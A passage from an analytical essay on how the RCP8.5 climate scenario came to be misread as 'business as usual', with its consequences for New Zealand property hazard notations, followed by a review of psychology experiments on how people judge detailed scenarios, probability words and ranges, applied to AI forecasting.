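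The tenfold rise was calculated from inputs that Riahi and colleagues chose, including how quickly energy efficiency would improve. They assumed that the energy needed per dollar of GDP would fall by 0.5% a year, although it had fallen by about 1% a year between 1940 and 2000. After a century at the slower rate, the same GDP takes about 65% more energy than it would at the historical rate.

### Higher than most no-policy scenarios

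RCP8.5 was one of four pathways. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios and chose four levels of forcing. The levels had to be far enough apart for climate models to give distinguishable results, and there had to be an even number of them so that none would be the clear middle.

RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of the baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy. Most baselines had emissions in 2100 closer to those of RCP6, the next pathway down. Van Vuuren and colleagues also warned that the pathways were not forecasts and that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them.

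The percentile means that about nine in ten published baselines had lower forcing than RCP8.5. It doesn't give the world a 10% chance of ending up higher, because modellers publish some extreme scenarios just to see what happens in them, and a team that publishes five versions of one scenario is counted five times.

The way researchers filled the four slots made RCP8.5 look more central than this. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and long-standing critic of how climate researchers use RCP8.5, points out in *The Real Costs of Implausible Scenarios* that two of the lower pathways had a double role.

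| Pathway | What it represented in the literature | The scenario chosen for it |
|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | Very low emissions | With climate policy |
| RCP4.5 | Moderate climate policy, or a very low baseline | With climate policy |
| RCP6 | Relatively high emissions despite climate policy, or a medium baseline | With climate policy |
| RCP8.5 | A high baseline | Without climate policy |

The middle column lists three baselines, but the downloadable data include only one. Someone using the data would naturally compare that baseline with the other three scenarios to see what climate policy achieves. Van Vuuren and colleagues said in 2011 that nobody should make this comparison, because four separate teams had built the scenarios and the differences between them might come from the models.

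### From "a" business-as-usual case to "the" business-as-usual case

From the start, Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a relatively conservative business as usual case", where "conservative" referred to slow progress in saving energy. In energy modelling, "business as usual" can simply mean that a scenario contains no climate policy, which was true of dozens of scenarios, including RCP8.5. To most other readers, the phrase means what will happen if we carry on as we are. When an interviewer asked Van Vuuren in 2026 whether the phrase had ever been a fair description of RCP8.5, he answered, according to Pielke, "No, that was always a wrong way to describe it."

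*A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a 2020 paper for scientists who design experiments on coral reefs, lists RCP8.5 as the "business-as-usual" scenario and RCP4.5 and RCP6 as moderate cuts in emissions, so the other two baselines no longer appear. Pielke says tens of thousands of papers have made the same pairing, and that the US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment treated RCP4.5 as a success for climate policy.

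Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them, in *On the death of RCP8.5*. A biologist who needed a future ocean temperature had little reason to read about coal prices. Delay made the problem worse, because the assumptions were out of date before most users saw the results. For the generation of scenarios after RCP8.5, five years passed between the emissions modelling and the last climate model runs, and studies of floods or harvests could start only after that.

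Journalists have since started calling RCP8.5 the worst case instead. *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), an E&E News article, was published with a summary saying that the scenario drew on "the worst possibilities scientists could imagine". That isn't right either, because about a tenth of the published baseline scenarios had even higher forcing.

### Hazard notations on the Kāpiti Coast

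In New Zealand, the scenario affected what councils told people about their homes. The Ministry for the Environment says the National Adaptation Plan recommends using a "middle of the road" scenario and SSP5-8.5 for detailed hazard assessments up to 2130. SSP5-8.5 is the successor to RCP8.5 and has the same forcing in 2100.

Pielke quotes a documentary in which residents of the Kāpiti Coast, near Wellington, say the council used a consultant's report based on RCP8.5 to put hazard notations on their property files. One resident blamed the notations for falling house prices and soaring insurance premiums. The dispute is older than this, however. *New Zealand's unmanaged retreat from climate change has begun* (MacManus, 2026) reports that the council first sent hazard maps to about 1,800 homeowners in 2012, and that residents have gone to court three times over the science. They might well have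 objected to maps based on a milder scenario too.

The national plan asked for two scenarios, which is a sensible way to test a sea wall or a sewage plant. But a property file either has a notation or doesn't, so a council that writes one has to choose how bad a future to plan for. Breaking Views' *New Zealand is planning for a climate future scientists now reject* (2026), a post on an opinion blog, argues that the law had already settled that choice by requiring councils to plan for the "likely" effects of climate change. RCP8.5 had no assigned likelihood, so councils could not know whether it met that standard.

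Official labels added to the confusion. The Ministry for the Environment's *Interim guidance on the use of new sea-level rise projections* accurately labels SSP5-8.5 "fossil fuel intensive development", rather than business as usual, in its list of recommended scenarios. But the list also includes a version of SSP5-8.5 with higher seas, labelled "upper likely range". In climate science, a likely range normally describes how far the sea would rise if emissions followed the scenario. A planner who has to identify the likely effects of climate change could easily think "likely" describes the emissions too.

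On 1 July 2026, the climate change minister, Simon Watts, wrote to councils that they "should not automatically" treat such scenarios as the central or most likely future. Officials are also reviewing what councils have done, according to interest.co.nz's *Government wants 'proportionate, evidence-based, value for money' decisions from councils*. Van Vuuren sympathised with the homeowners. He thought RCP8.5 was useful for someone worried about 2150 but "completely unfair" as a basis for valuing a house with a 30-year mortgage.

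The risk itself remains. MacManus reports that the bank Westpac said in November it would consider natural hazards when making home loans, and insurers already price them. Residents who can challenge a council's choice of scenario in court can't challenge a bank's.

### The challenge and the defence in 2020

Researchers began questioning the scenario well before New Zealand's minister did. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi asked whether the world had enough recoverable coal for it. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Hausfather and colleagues recall that he and Peters argued RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had stopped growing.

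Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year. Woodwell Climate's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* summarises their argument that total CO2 emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the scenario. They also found that, of the pathways, it was the closest to what current and stated policies would produce by mid-century.

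A match between total emissions is weaker evidence than it sounds, because paths with different trends can have similar totals. If emissions start at 100 and rise by 2 a year, they reach 118 in the tenth year and total 1,090 over the ten years. If they instead rise by 4 a year until they reach 112 in the fourth year, then stay there, they total 1,096. The totals differ by less than 1%, but in the tenth year emissions are still rising in the first case and have been flat since the fourth year in the second.

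The two sides were also answering different questions. Warming depends on the total amount of CO2 emitted, so someone assessing flood risk in 2045 can reasonably use a pathway that matches total emissions up to then, even if it is wrong about later decades. Hausfather and Peters were mainly concerned with the end of the century, when yearly emissions in RCP8.5 have tripled. The defence does little to support the late-century part of the scenario, which was also the part that made the headlines.

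### Why climate modellers dropped it

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out seven scenarios for the next generation of climate models. They write that emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The first two reflect changes since 2011, but the scenario's change in label from "business as usual" to "implausible" also reflects a mistake about where it originally stood in the range of emissions scenarios.

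Hausfather and colleagues have estimated how much each contributed. The new "Medium" scenario, in which governments keep their present policies, leads to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7 °C less than RCP8.5. But the average baseline in the IPCC's latest collection of scenarios leads to about 3.5 °C, only 0.7 °C more than "Medium". The researchers consider 0.7 °C the better estimate of what policy and technology have achieved, though nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Anyone who takes RCP8.5 as business as usual would credit climate action with more than twice that reduction.

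The label also gave opponents of climate policy something easy to attack. President Trump announced that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". The IPCC had left researchers to develop these scenarios, and the researchers had said in 2011 that the scenarios were not forecasts. But by the time of Trump's announcement, so many people had used RCP8.5 as a forecast that the correction was hard to explain.

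Dropping the scenario doesn't rule out severe warming. The new "High" scenario assumes that governments abandon existing policies, and leads to about 3.3 °C of warming, with a range of 2.5–4.4 °C because scientists are uncertain how strongly the climate responds. Even under "Medium", there is roughly a 2% chance of 4 °C or more. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from the energy modellers' consortium IAMC, preliminary estimates no longer stay below 1.5 °C even for the lowest new scenario.

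### Should experts give scenarios probabilities?

Ten years before RCP8.5, climate researchers were already arguing about whether to say how likely emissions scenarios were. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios without saying which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that experts should assess how likely the warming was, because users would otherwise supply their own probabilities. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest". In their view, emissions depend on human choices, which have no meaningful probabilities. Nakicenovic later helped write both 2011 papers on RCP8.5, which took the approach he had defended.

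Schneider's case starts from the premise that people who have to act need likelihoods. Suppose a sea wall costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the sea rose by a metre. On average, it pays for itself only if the chance of that rise is above 10%. A council without likelihoods can look for a plan that copes with any of the scenarios, such as buying land for a wall now and building it only if the sea rises fast. But New Zealand's councils had to decide what was "likely", and they could not determine that by testing plans against scenarios.

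RCP8.5 strongly supports the premise about users. Readers treated "business as usual" as a probability, though nobody had calculated one. The scenario developers had avoided a middle scenario, and readers chose the highest one instead. The developers' paper included a statement about likelihood, but it didn't reach the biologists or the property files. This shows that leaving out probabilities failed, but not that including them would have worked. The LEAP researchers published percentages for AI progress and misdescribed their own figures.

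Schneider's argument also assumes that experts' probabilities are better than the guesses they replace, which is less clear from the record. When RCP8.5 came out, emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, solar power was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars. Experts asked in 2011 might have overestimated the probability of high emissions, and giving a number would have made the mistake seem more authoritative. But they would probably not have called RCP8.5 the most likely baseline, since their own review placed it near the top of the range. Even a rough statement, such as "less likely than RCP6 if there is no climate policy", would have contradicted the "business as usual" label.

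Later researchers did calculate probabilities. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) used a large set of probabilistic emissions projections and put the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions in 2100 well below 1%. The chance that emissions follow any one line exactly is practically zero, so only a range or a threshold, such as "at least as high as SSP5-8.5", can have a useful probability. The figure depends on how the projections were made, and nobody can check it until 2100.

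On the other hand, the claim that human choices have no meaningful probabilities is hard to reconcile with the 2026 decision. Van Vuuren and colleagues use "plausible" much as the IPCC does, so when they call SSP5-8.5 implausible, they mean its likelihood is negligible. Their reasons are mostly about human choices. They even expect people to consider the highest and lowest of the new scenarios less likely than those in between. If evidence about policy and prices can show that one scenario's probability is close to zero, it can also inform estimates of how likely the others are.

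A weaker version of the claim still holds. Van Vuuren and colleagues give no percentages because calculating them takes "subjective judgments that are not widely shared". The record gives no reason to doubt that experts disagree on these judgments.

A probability for high emissions is also less useful to readers who can change those emissions. If ministers who set emissions policy hear that high emissions are likely, they may change the policy and make the forecast wrong. Van Vuuren says he normally uses the scenarios in climate negotiations, where the readers are the people making the choices. Negotiators would get more from a conditional forecast, such as the warming to expect if present policies stay in place. But the Kāpiti Coast council has almost no influence on global emissions, so a probability would have been useful to it.

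Grubler and Nakicenovic were right that researchers should not study only the likeliest futures. The world could reach 4 °C of warming with lower emissions than RCP8.5's if the climate responds more strongly than expected, and studies using that scenario help show what such a world would be like. This justifies running an extreme scenario through a climate model, but not omitting its likelihood when the results go to a council.

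### How far the comparison with AI holds

The OECD and the UK Government Office for Science also give no likelihoods for their scenarios, so their readers, like RCP8.5's users, have to infer likelihood from the labels. The OECD's "progress continues" is the closest counterpart to "business as usual". Both phrases refer to an existing trend and sound like what will happen by default, but they obscure large changes, a tenfold rise in coal use in RCP8.5 and eight doublings of task length in the OECD's scenario.

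RCP8.5 and the least advanced of the UK's 2023 AI scenarios both went out of date because their writers expected too little of a technology. Solar panels became cheap faster than RCP8.5's 2011 storyline allowed, and events moved away from the top of the climate range. AI, by contrast, overtook the lowest capability level in the UK scenarios in less than three years. RCP8.5 is therefore not a good reason to conclude that the most extreme AI scenario is probably exaggerated.

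AI researchers also have less evidence for placing a scenario within a range. Van Vuuren and colleagues could place RCP8.5 near the 90th percentile because other teams had published hundreds of scenarios in comparable units. Nobody can do the same for "Take-Off" or "progress accelerates". Once emissions are given, climate models calculate the warming from well-tested physics, while economists still disagree about what very capable AI would do to growth or wages.

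In one respect, the case for giving probabilities is stronger for AI than for emissions, because people can check the forecasts sooner. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will have a given capability in 2030, we will know the result in about four years, and after many such forecasts we can see whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. Emissions forecasts for 2100 will be resolved too late to help anyone choose between forecasters working today.

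The objection about human choices is also stronger for AI. Emissions come from billions of people and nearly 200 governments, so no single decision changes the total much. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and their managers read the forecasts. If two or three of these companies decided to pause, a probability forecast for 2027 could be out of date within a week.

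## Experiments on how people read detailed futures, uncertain words and ranges

Users of RCP8.5 assigned the scenario a likelihood, which its developers had declined to do. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people form such judgements, mostly by giving students short descriptions and asking them how probable each one is. A few researchers have worked with professional forecasters or planners, and two recent surveys asked the public about AI.

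### Five details at 70 per cent

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. If a scenario contains five independent details, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all five come true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A reader taking the details one at a time could reasonably agree with each, even though at least one would be wrong about five times out of six.

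Details in a good scenario usually support one another, so the probability of the whole scenario falls more slowly with each added detail than if they were independent. If the first of five details has a 70% chance and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46%. This chance can never exceed that of the least likely detail, however well the story fits together. The chance that every event happens in a story with as many dated events as *AI 2027* is close to zero, even if most of them are likely.

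The same arithmetic makes failures easy to overlook. A plan with five steps, each 70% likely to work, fails 83% of the time, but no single way of failing is likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who published experiments on the conjunction rule in 1983, warned that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios will favour success, because it makes one coherent story.

### Forecasters in Istanbul

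In July 1982, 115 people at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the probability of events in the following year. Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged an event alone, and another judged it together with a possible cause. In a separate test, 245 Canadian students did the same for a flood.

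| Event in 1983 | Judged by | Event alone | Event with a cause | Cause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | The Soviet Union invades Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | Oil prices rise dramatically |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | An earthquake in California |

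The percentages are geometric means, which give less weight to a few very high answers than ordinary averages do. In every row, the more detailed event has the higher estimate, although it can't be more probable. The forecasters who judged the invasion and the diplomatic break together gave an estimate more than three times as high as those who judged the break alone.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are to happen. If the Soviet Union did invade Poland, a break in relations with the United States would be quite likely. That high conditional probability then raises people's estimate of the chance of both events. Readers of a scenario band can make the same mistake when they confuse the growth forecast under the "rapid" scenario with the forecast for growth overall.

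A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break gave the mistaken estimate, because they failed to imagine how a break might happen. Someone who had not thought of Poland could sensibly raise his estimate of a break after reading the longer version. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself.

Tests in which each person sees both statements rule that out. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a Mr F. had been picked at random for a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the statement about age referred to an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of another 90 students made the same error. The link between age and heart attacks had made the longer statement seem more probable, much as a link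 between AI and layoffs does in a story about the economy.

The researchers chose problems that would produce errors, so these percentages don't show how often people break the rule in everyday life. They also thought that tests in which each person saw only one version were closer to real decisions. An official who reads about a market crash caused by AI doesn't usually see a market crash listed on its own for comparison.

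### What people mean by "probable"

The best-known of these problems describes Linda, a 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. About 80–90% of participants judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. In *The ‘Conjunction Fallacy’ Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that many of these people had not made a mistake, because "probable" can mean "plausible" or "credible" in ordinary language. The description of Linda is irrelevant to the mathematical answer, so participants who assume that it matters will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it relevant.

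To test this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. They then asked the students to explain the question to an imaginary person who didn't know the word "probability". Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical explanation. The sample is small, and the students explained the word after answering, so some may have described how they had reached their answer rather than how they had first understood the word.

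Two of the 1983 experiments are also hard to reconcile with the argument. In one, students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also appeared. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, although the question did not contain the word "probability". The extra green made the sequence look more typical of a mostly green die.

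The other experiment asked 147 students for percentages, and 65% gave a higher one for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. Misunderstanding the word "probable" can't explain this result, because Hertwig and Gigerenzer themselves count percentages as a mathematical meaning of probability.

Both sides agree that asking people to count reduces errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects*, a 2001 paper on this dispute, notes that later studies also found fewer errors in the Linda problem when they asked for numbers of women. The two sides disagree about why. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting makes it easy to see that one group is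 part of another, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought it removes the ambiguity of "probable".

Researchers have had a similar argument about "and", which can mean "or" or "and then" in everyday speech. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, used this ambiguity to question the experiments, and Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, disputed their reasoning. In the 1983 paper, 72% of 93 people thought the tennis champion Björn Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the final than to lose the first set. To check how people read the statements, the researchers asked another 56 people, all at Stanford University, to mark which results would fit each one. Nearly all read "lose the first set but win the match" in its standard sense.

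The ambiguity of "probable" is itself a danger for readers of scenarios. A student who takes "probable" to mean "credible as a story" gives a reasonable answer to a different question. A minister who reads an AI scenario the same way may then spend money as if the story's credibility were its probability.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would reach a major end-of-season game, but the two groups'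 predictions of its wins and losses did not differ. In both experiments, asking participants to explain the outcome as well made no further difference.

Writing an explanation of an event can also make it seem more likely. In 1977, Ross and colleagues gave participants the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done something, such as joining the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was invented, but they still came to think it more likely. In some studies, the change lasted at least a week. Reynolds and co-authors describe a 1982 experiment in which people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. They then thought the event more likely to happen to them, and the exercise influenced whether they later complied with a request.

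One explanation is that people judge an event likelier when examples come to mind quickly. Koehler (1991) reviewed the studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposed another, that people explaining an outcome temporarily assume it is true and check how well the evidence fits, which leads them to neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that requires this assumption should make the outcome seem likelier. Citrini Research asks readers to make the assumption by writing its memo as if the crisis had already happened. A preface that calls the memo a scenario may not undo the effect, since Ross's participants also knew they were explaining something invented.

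These experiments don't show how large the effect would be for a published scenario. The participants imagined or explained an outcome because a researcher told them to, while a busy reader may skim. Someone in a day-long tabletop exercise about AI is more like the participants than someone who reads a headline.

The best-tested way to reduce this bias is to have people explain a different outcome too. Several teams had found that explaining the opposite outcome works. In two experiments reported in *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) found that any plausible alternative works, because people who explain a second outcome go on to think of others unprompted. In a third experiment, the method's success depended on how plausible the alternative seemed. These results favour presenting several scenarios over a single story, and suggest that an alternative that readers find implausible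 does little good.

### Two scenarios and a worse forecast

Simply giving people two scenarios may not have the same effect. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave 68 business students in Turkey graphs of past weekly demand for six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand for each product, estimated the chance that the true figure would be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. One group received only the graphs. Another also received a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and the third received strongly worded versions.

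The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. They also used each student's stated confidence to calculate how much variation the student expected, which the table gives as a standard deviation. With this kind of noise, demand is within one standard deviation of its average about two-thirds of the time.

| | No scenarios | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
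|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of forecasts from 125 | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Variation expected for steadier products (true value 12.5) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Variation expected for noisier products (true value 25) | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Expected total sales from production plans | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Students given scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production plans. A standard forecasting program, using only the graphs, had an average error of 10.7. The scenarios also did not make students less sure of themselves. All three groups expected far too little variation, with no significant difference between them. They also hardly noticed that demand for some products varied twice as much as for others.

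Goodwin and colleagues concluded that scenarios made forecasts worse because of how people reacted to the last point on the graph. People who forecast by eye tend to treat the latest rise or fall as a trend. When demand in the last week was 10 units above average, students without scenarios forecast roughly 11 units too high for the steadier products, and students with scenarios about 15 units too high. Students with scenarios seem to have accepted the one that matched the latest movement and ignored the other. An optimistic scenario after a good week gave them a reason to believe in a rise that was only noise. They didn't notice that the scenarios had made their forecasts worse, and rated the scenarios' usefulness for forecasting above 4 out of 5.

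The design put scenarios at a disadvantage for accuracy because demand varied randomly around a fixed level. The stories contained no information about demand, so moving a forecast away from 125 made it worse. A scenario that warns of a real change could improve a forecast. The overconfidence result doesn't have this problem, because reading about two opposite futures could have led students to expect more variation, but it didn't.

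The tendency to pick the matching story may matter for AI scenarios because AI news arrives weekly. After a strong model release, readers may remember the "rapid" scenario and forget the "slow" one, and do the reverse after a disappointing release. This is a guess from a similar task, since nobody in the experiment was forecasting AI.

Seeing two scenarios can also change how people read each one. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019) asked people to forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them, even though the forecast for one scenario shouldn't depend on whether another is available. If the same thing happens with AI, showing "slow" beside "rapid" would make the forecasts for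 the two scenarios differ more. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed read all three descriptions, yet their growth forecasts for the bands were fairly close together.

### When scenarios widened people's ranges

Scenarios raised people's confidence in their forecasts in three earlier experiments. In 1987, Schnaars and Topol added optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios to sales graphs, and forecasters became more confident but no more accurate. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013), in *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, found that scenarios also raised confidence in forecasts given as ranges. In 1996, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts up to five decades ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none.

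Schoemaker found the opposite in 1993. MBA students gave ranges for figures relevant to a business question they had chosen, such as profit margin or market share, and widened those ranges after working with scenarios. This was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the experiment had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges because someone asked them to think again. The MBA students also knew their subject better than the psychology students knew world population, which may be another reason for the difference.

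Schoemaker argues that scenarios counteract one bias with another. Detailed stories make extreme outcomes seem more likely than they are, which leads people who were too sure of a middle outcome to consider a wider range. If he is right, a scenario's value depends on how readers use it. A planner who uses an extreme AI scenario to widen her range for tax revenue may get a better range, but if she uses it to estimate the chance of that exact future, the same bias will make her estimate too high.

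### Transport planners in the United States

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports the most relevant experiments for governments, which took place in three day-long workshops on American freight transport. Public agencies had invited experts, including federal and state planners, transport executives and owners of haulage firms, to advise on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert first studied one scenario in a group, then heard how the other groups had judged the same investments in their own scenarios.

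Scenarios changed many individual judgements but barely changed overall confidence. Experts at a state transport department changed their advice or their confidence in 55% of 343 judgements, yet the share they called "highly certain" was 46% both before and after. At a port, 69% of 285 judgements changed, while average confidence rose from 81.1% to 81.4%. These results are evidence against the claims that scenarios cure overconfidence or that they always increase it.

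Experts tended to change their judgements to match the scenario they had studied. At the port, when experts changed their judgement of an investment that was useful in their scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, they became less favourable 69% of the time, compared with 53% for all changed judgements. Experts who had been certain at the start changed fewer of their judgements, about 37%.

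Part of this shift may have come from other group members rather than from the scenario. Each group discussed the investments and voted on them before its members answered again, and Phadnis and colleagues used those votes to decide which investments counted as useful. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so no control group discussed the investments without a scenario. But government departments also discuss scenarios in groups, so the combined effect of scenario and discussion is what matters to them. That effect suggests that the choice of scenarios can bias the advice groups give. A health department that studies only futures with widespread use of AI may come to favour plans that suit such futures.

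In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. They picked the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, in 65% of cases before the workshop and 50% after working through several scenarios. Support for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This is the best evidence here for using scenarios to test plans, as the UK Government Office for Science intends. However, the experts were not responsible for the final decisions, and the researchers measured their views on the day, so the effect may have faded before any money was spent.

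### "Likely", "could" and "strongly expect"

Scenario writers often use words instead of probabilities. The Turkish students read either that there might be "slightly higher demand" for a phone or that the company would "strongly expect even higher demand". The wording made no significant difference to their forecasts. The two versions may have been too similar, or the students may have found it hard to turn the strength of the wording into a number.

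The IPCC defines its probability words with numerical ranges. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In 2009, David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por published an experiment in which members of the American public read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probability each one expressed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended. Their views on climate change also affected how they read the words. Putting the numerical range beside the word brought answers closer to the definitions and made readers agree more with one another. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern among the public in 24 countries.

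A definition in an annex is therefore not enough, even for a familiar word like "likely". It is less adequate for "rapid" and "extreme", since those words don't refer to probability at all.

People misread "can" and "could" in a different way. Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková showed people the distribution of a set of outcomes, such as how long the batteries in a batch had lasted, and asked them to complete a sentence about how long a battery "can" last. People tended to choose the top of the range, which few batteries reach. Yet people who read statements about what "can" happen tended to think the outcome fairly probable, so a speaker who correctly uses the word for a rare extreme may lead listeners to expect it.

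Warnings about AI rely heavily on the word "could." When Dario Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20%, he may have meant that this was a realistic danger or that he expected it to happen. This research suggests that many listeners would hear something close to an expectation.

### How people read a range

A wide range is more likely to contain the true value than a narrow one, but it is less useful. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, an inflation forecast of 6–9% may help a listener more than one of 3–12%. Forecasters who want to be useful therefore have a reason to give narrow ranges. Readers can't judge a range unless they know how often the true value should fall outside it.

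Pictures of ranges can mislead people who understand the numbers. The US National Hurricane Center publishes maps with a cone that starts at a storm's current position and widens along its expected path because forecasts further ahead are less certain. The cone shows where the storm's centre will probably go, and the centre stays inside it about two-thirds of the time. In a 2016 study by Ian Ruginski and colleagues, people without training in weather forecasting judged likely damage from several versions of such a map. Those who saw a cone were more likely to mistakenly think that the storm itself would grow than those who saw a bundle of possible paths.

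A fan-shaped chart of AI's effect on GDP resembles a hurricane cone. Readers could mistake the widening fan for a growing effect of AI, when it may show only that forecasters know less about 2050 than about 2030. They could also easily mistake the edge of the fan for a limit on possible outcomes.

Organisations sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. Participants read about figures such as unemployment or migration, presented as a single number, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all. The verbal statement reduced it more. The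 participants were members of the public reading about present or past facts. A range for GDP in 2030 is far wider than a range for last month's unemployment, so ranges in AI forecasts could reduce trust more.

### Testing AI timelines on the public

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, Menon and Zhang (2025) told some of 2,440 American adults that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and gave a control group no such forecast. People who read the earlier dates were generally no more worried about losing jobs than those who read the later ones, and no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment compared with the control group, but didn't change which policies people wanted.

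According to UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read about rapid development expected automation somewhat sooner. They evidently understood the message and believed some of it, but this did not change what they wanted the government to do.

This result is useful evidence against the fear that a dramatic forecast will panic the public. It is weaker evidence about detailed scenarios, because the experiment varied the date and not the amount of detail. *AI 2027* includes a date, but it also describes a company, a theft and a whistleblower, and the older experiments suggest that such details make a future seem more likely.

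Many people also know little that would help them question a vivid story. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found limited knowledge of AI and automation and widespread pessimism about their effect on jobs. A scenario with mass unemployment would match what many respondents already expected. Both surveys covered the general public. Officials may react differently, since they read scenarios for work and have colleagues who can question them.

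## How a forecasting tool can show what it knows and what it does not

Readers tend to supply their own likelihood when a scenario has none, and few look up a definition in an annex. The builder of a forecasting tool therefore has to put sources, limits and likelihoods next to the label. The invented website with one slider is simple enough to fix completely. Its formula sets yearly GDP growth at 2% plus one twentieth of yearly growth in AI capability. At 45% capability growth, the website shows a GDP of 152 after ten years, the label "rapid" and a remark about mass unemployment.

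### Marking each statement

The builder can start by marking every statement as calculated, elicited or written. The growth in output is calculated, but the claim about mass unemployment is written, so the builder can delete it, print the reasoning behind it, or extend the model to calculate unemployment. Extending the model is a lot of work, as Korinek and colleagues' treatment of job losses shows. For a small tool, the statement "This site does not calculate jobs or wages" is more useful than a guess.

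Some results need two marks. For example, Anthropic's economists calculated a growth figure from survey answers, and Michigan Public mistakenly attributed it to the respondents. Mistakes like this show that readers confuse the sources of a number, but not whether a mark would prevent the confusion. The builder could test that by showing half the visitors the old page without marks.

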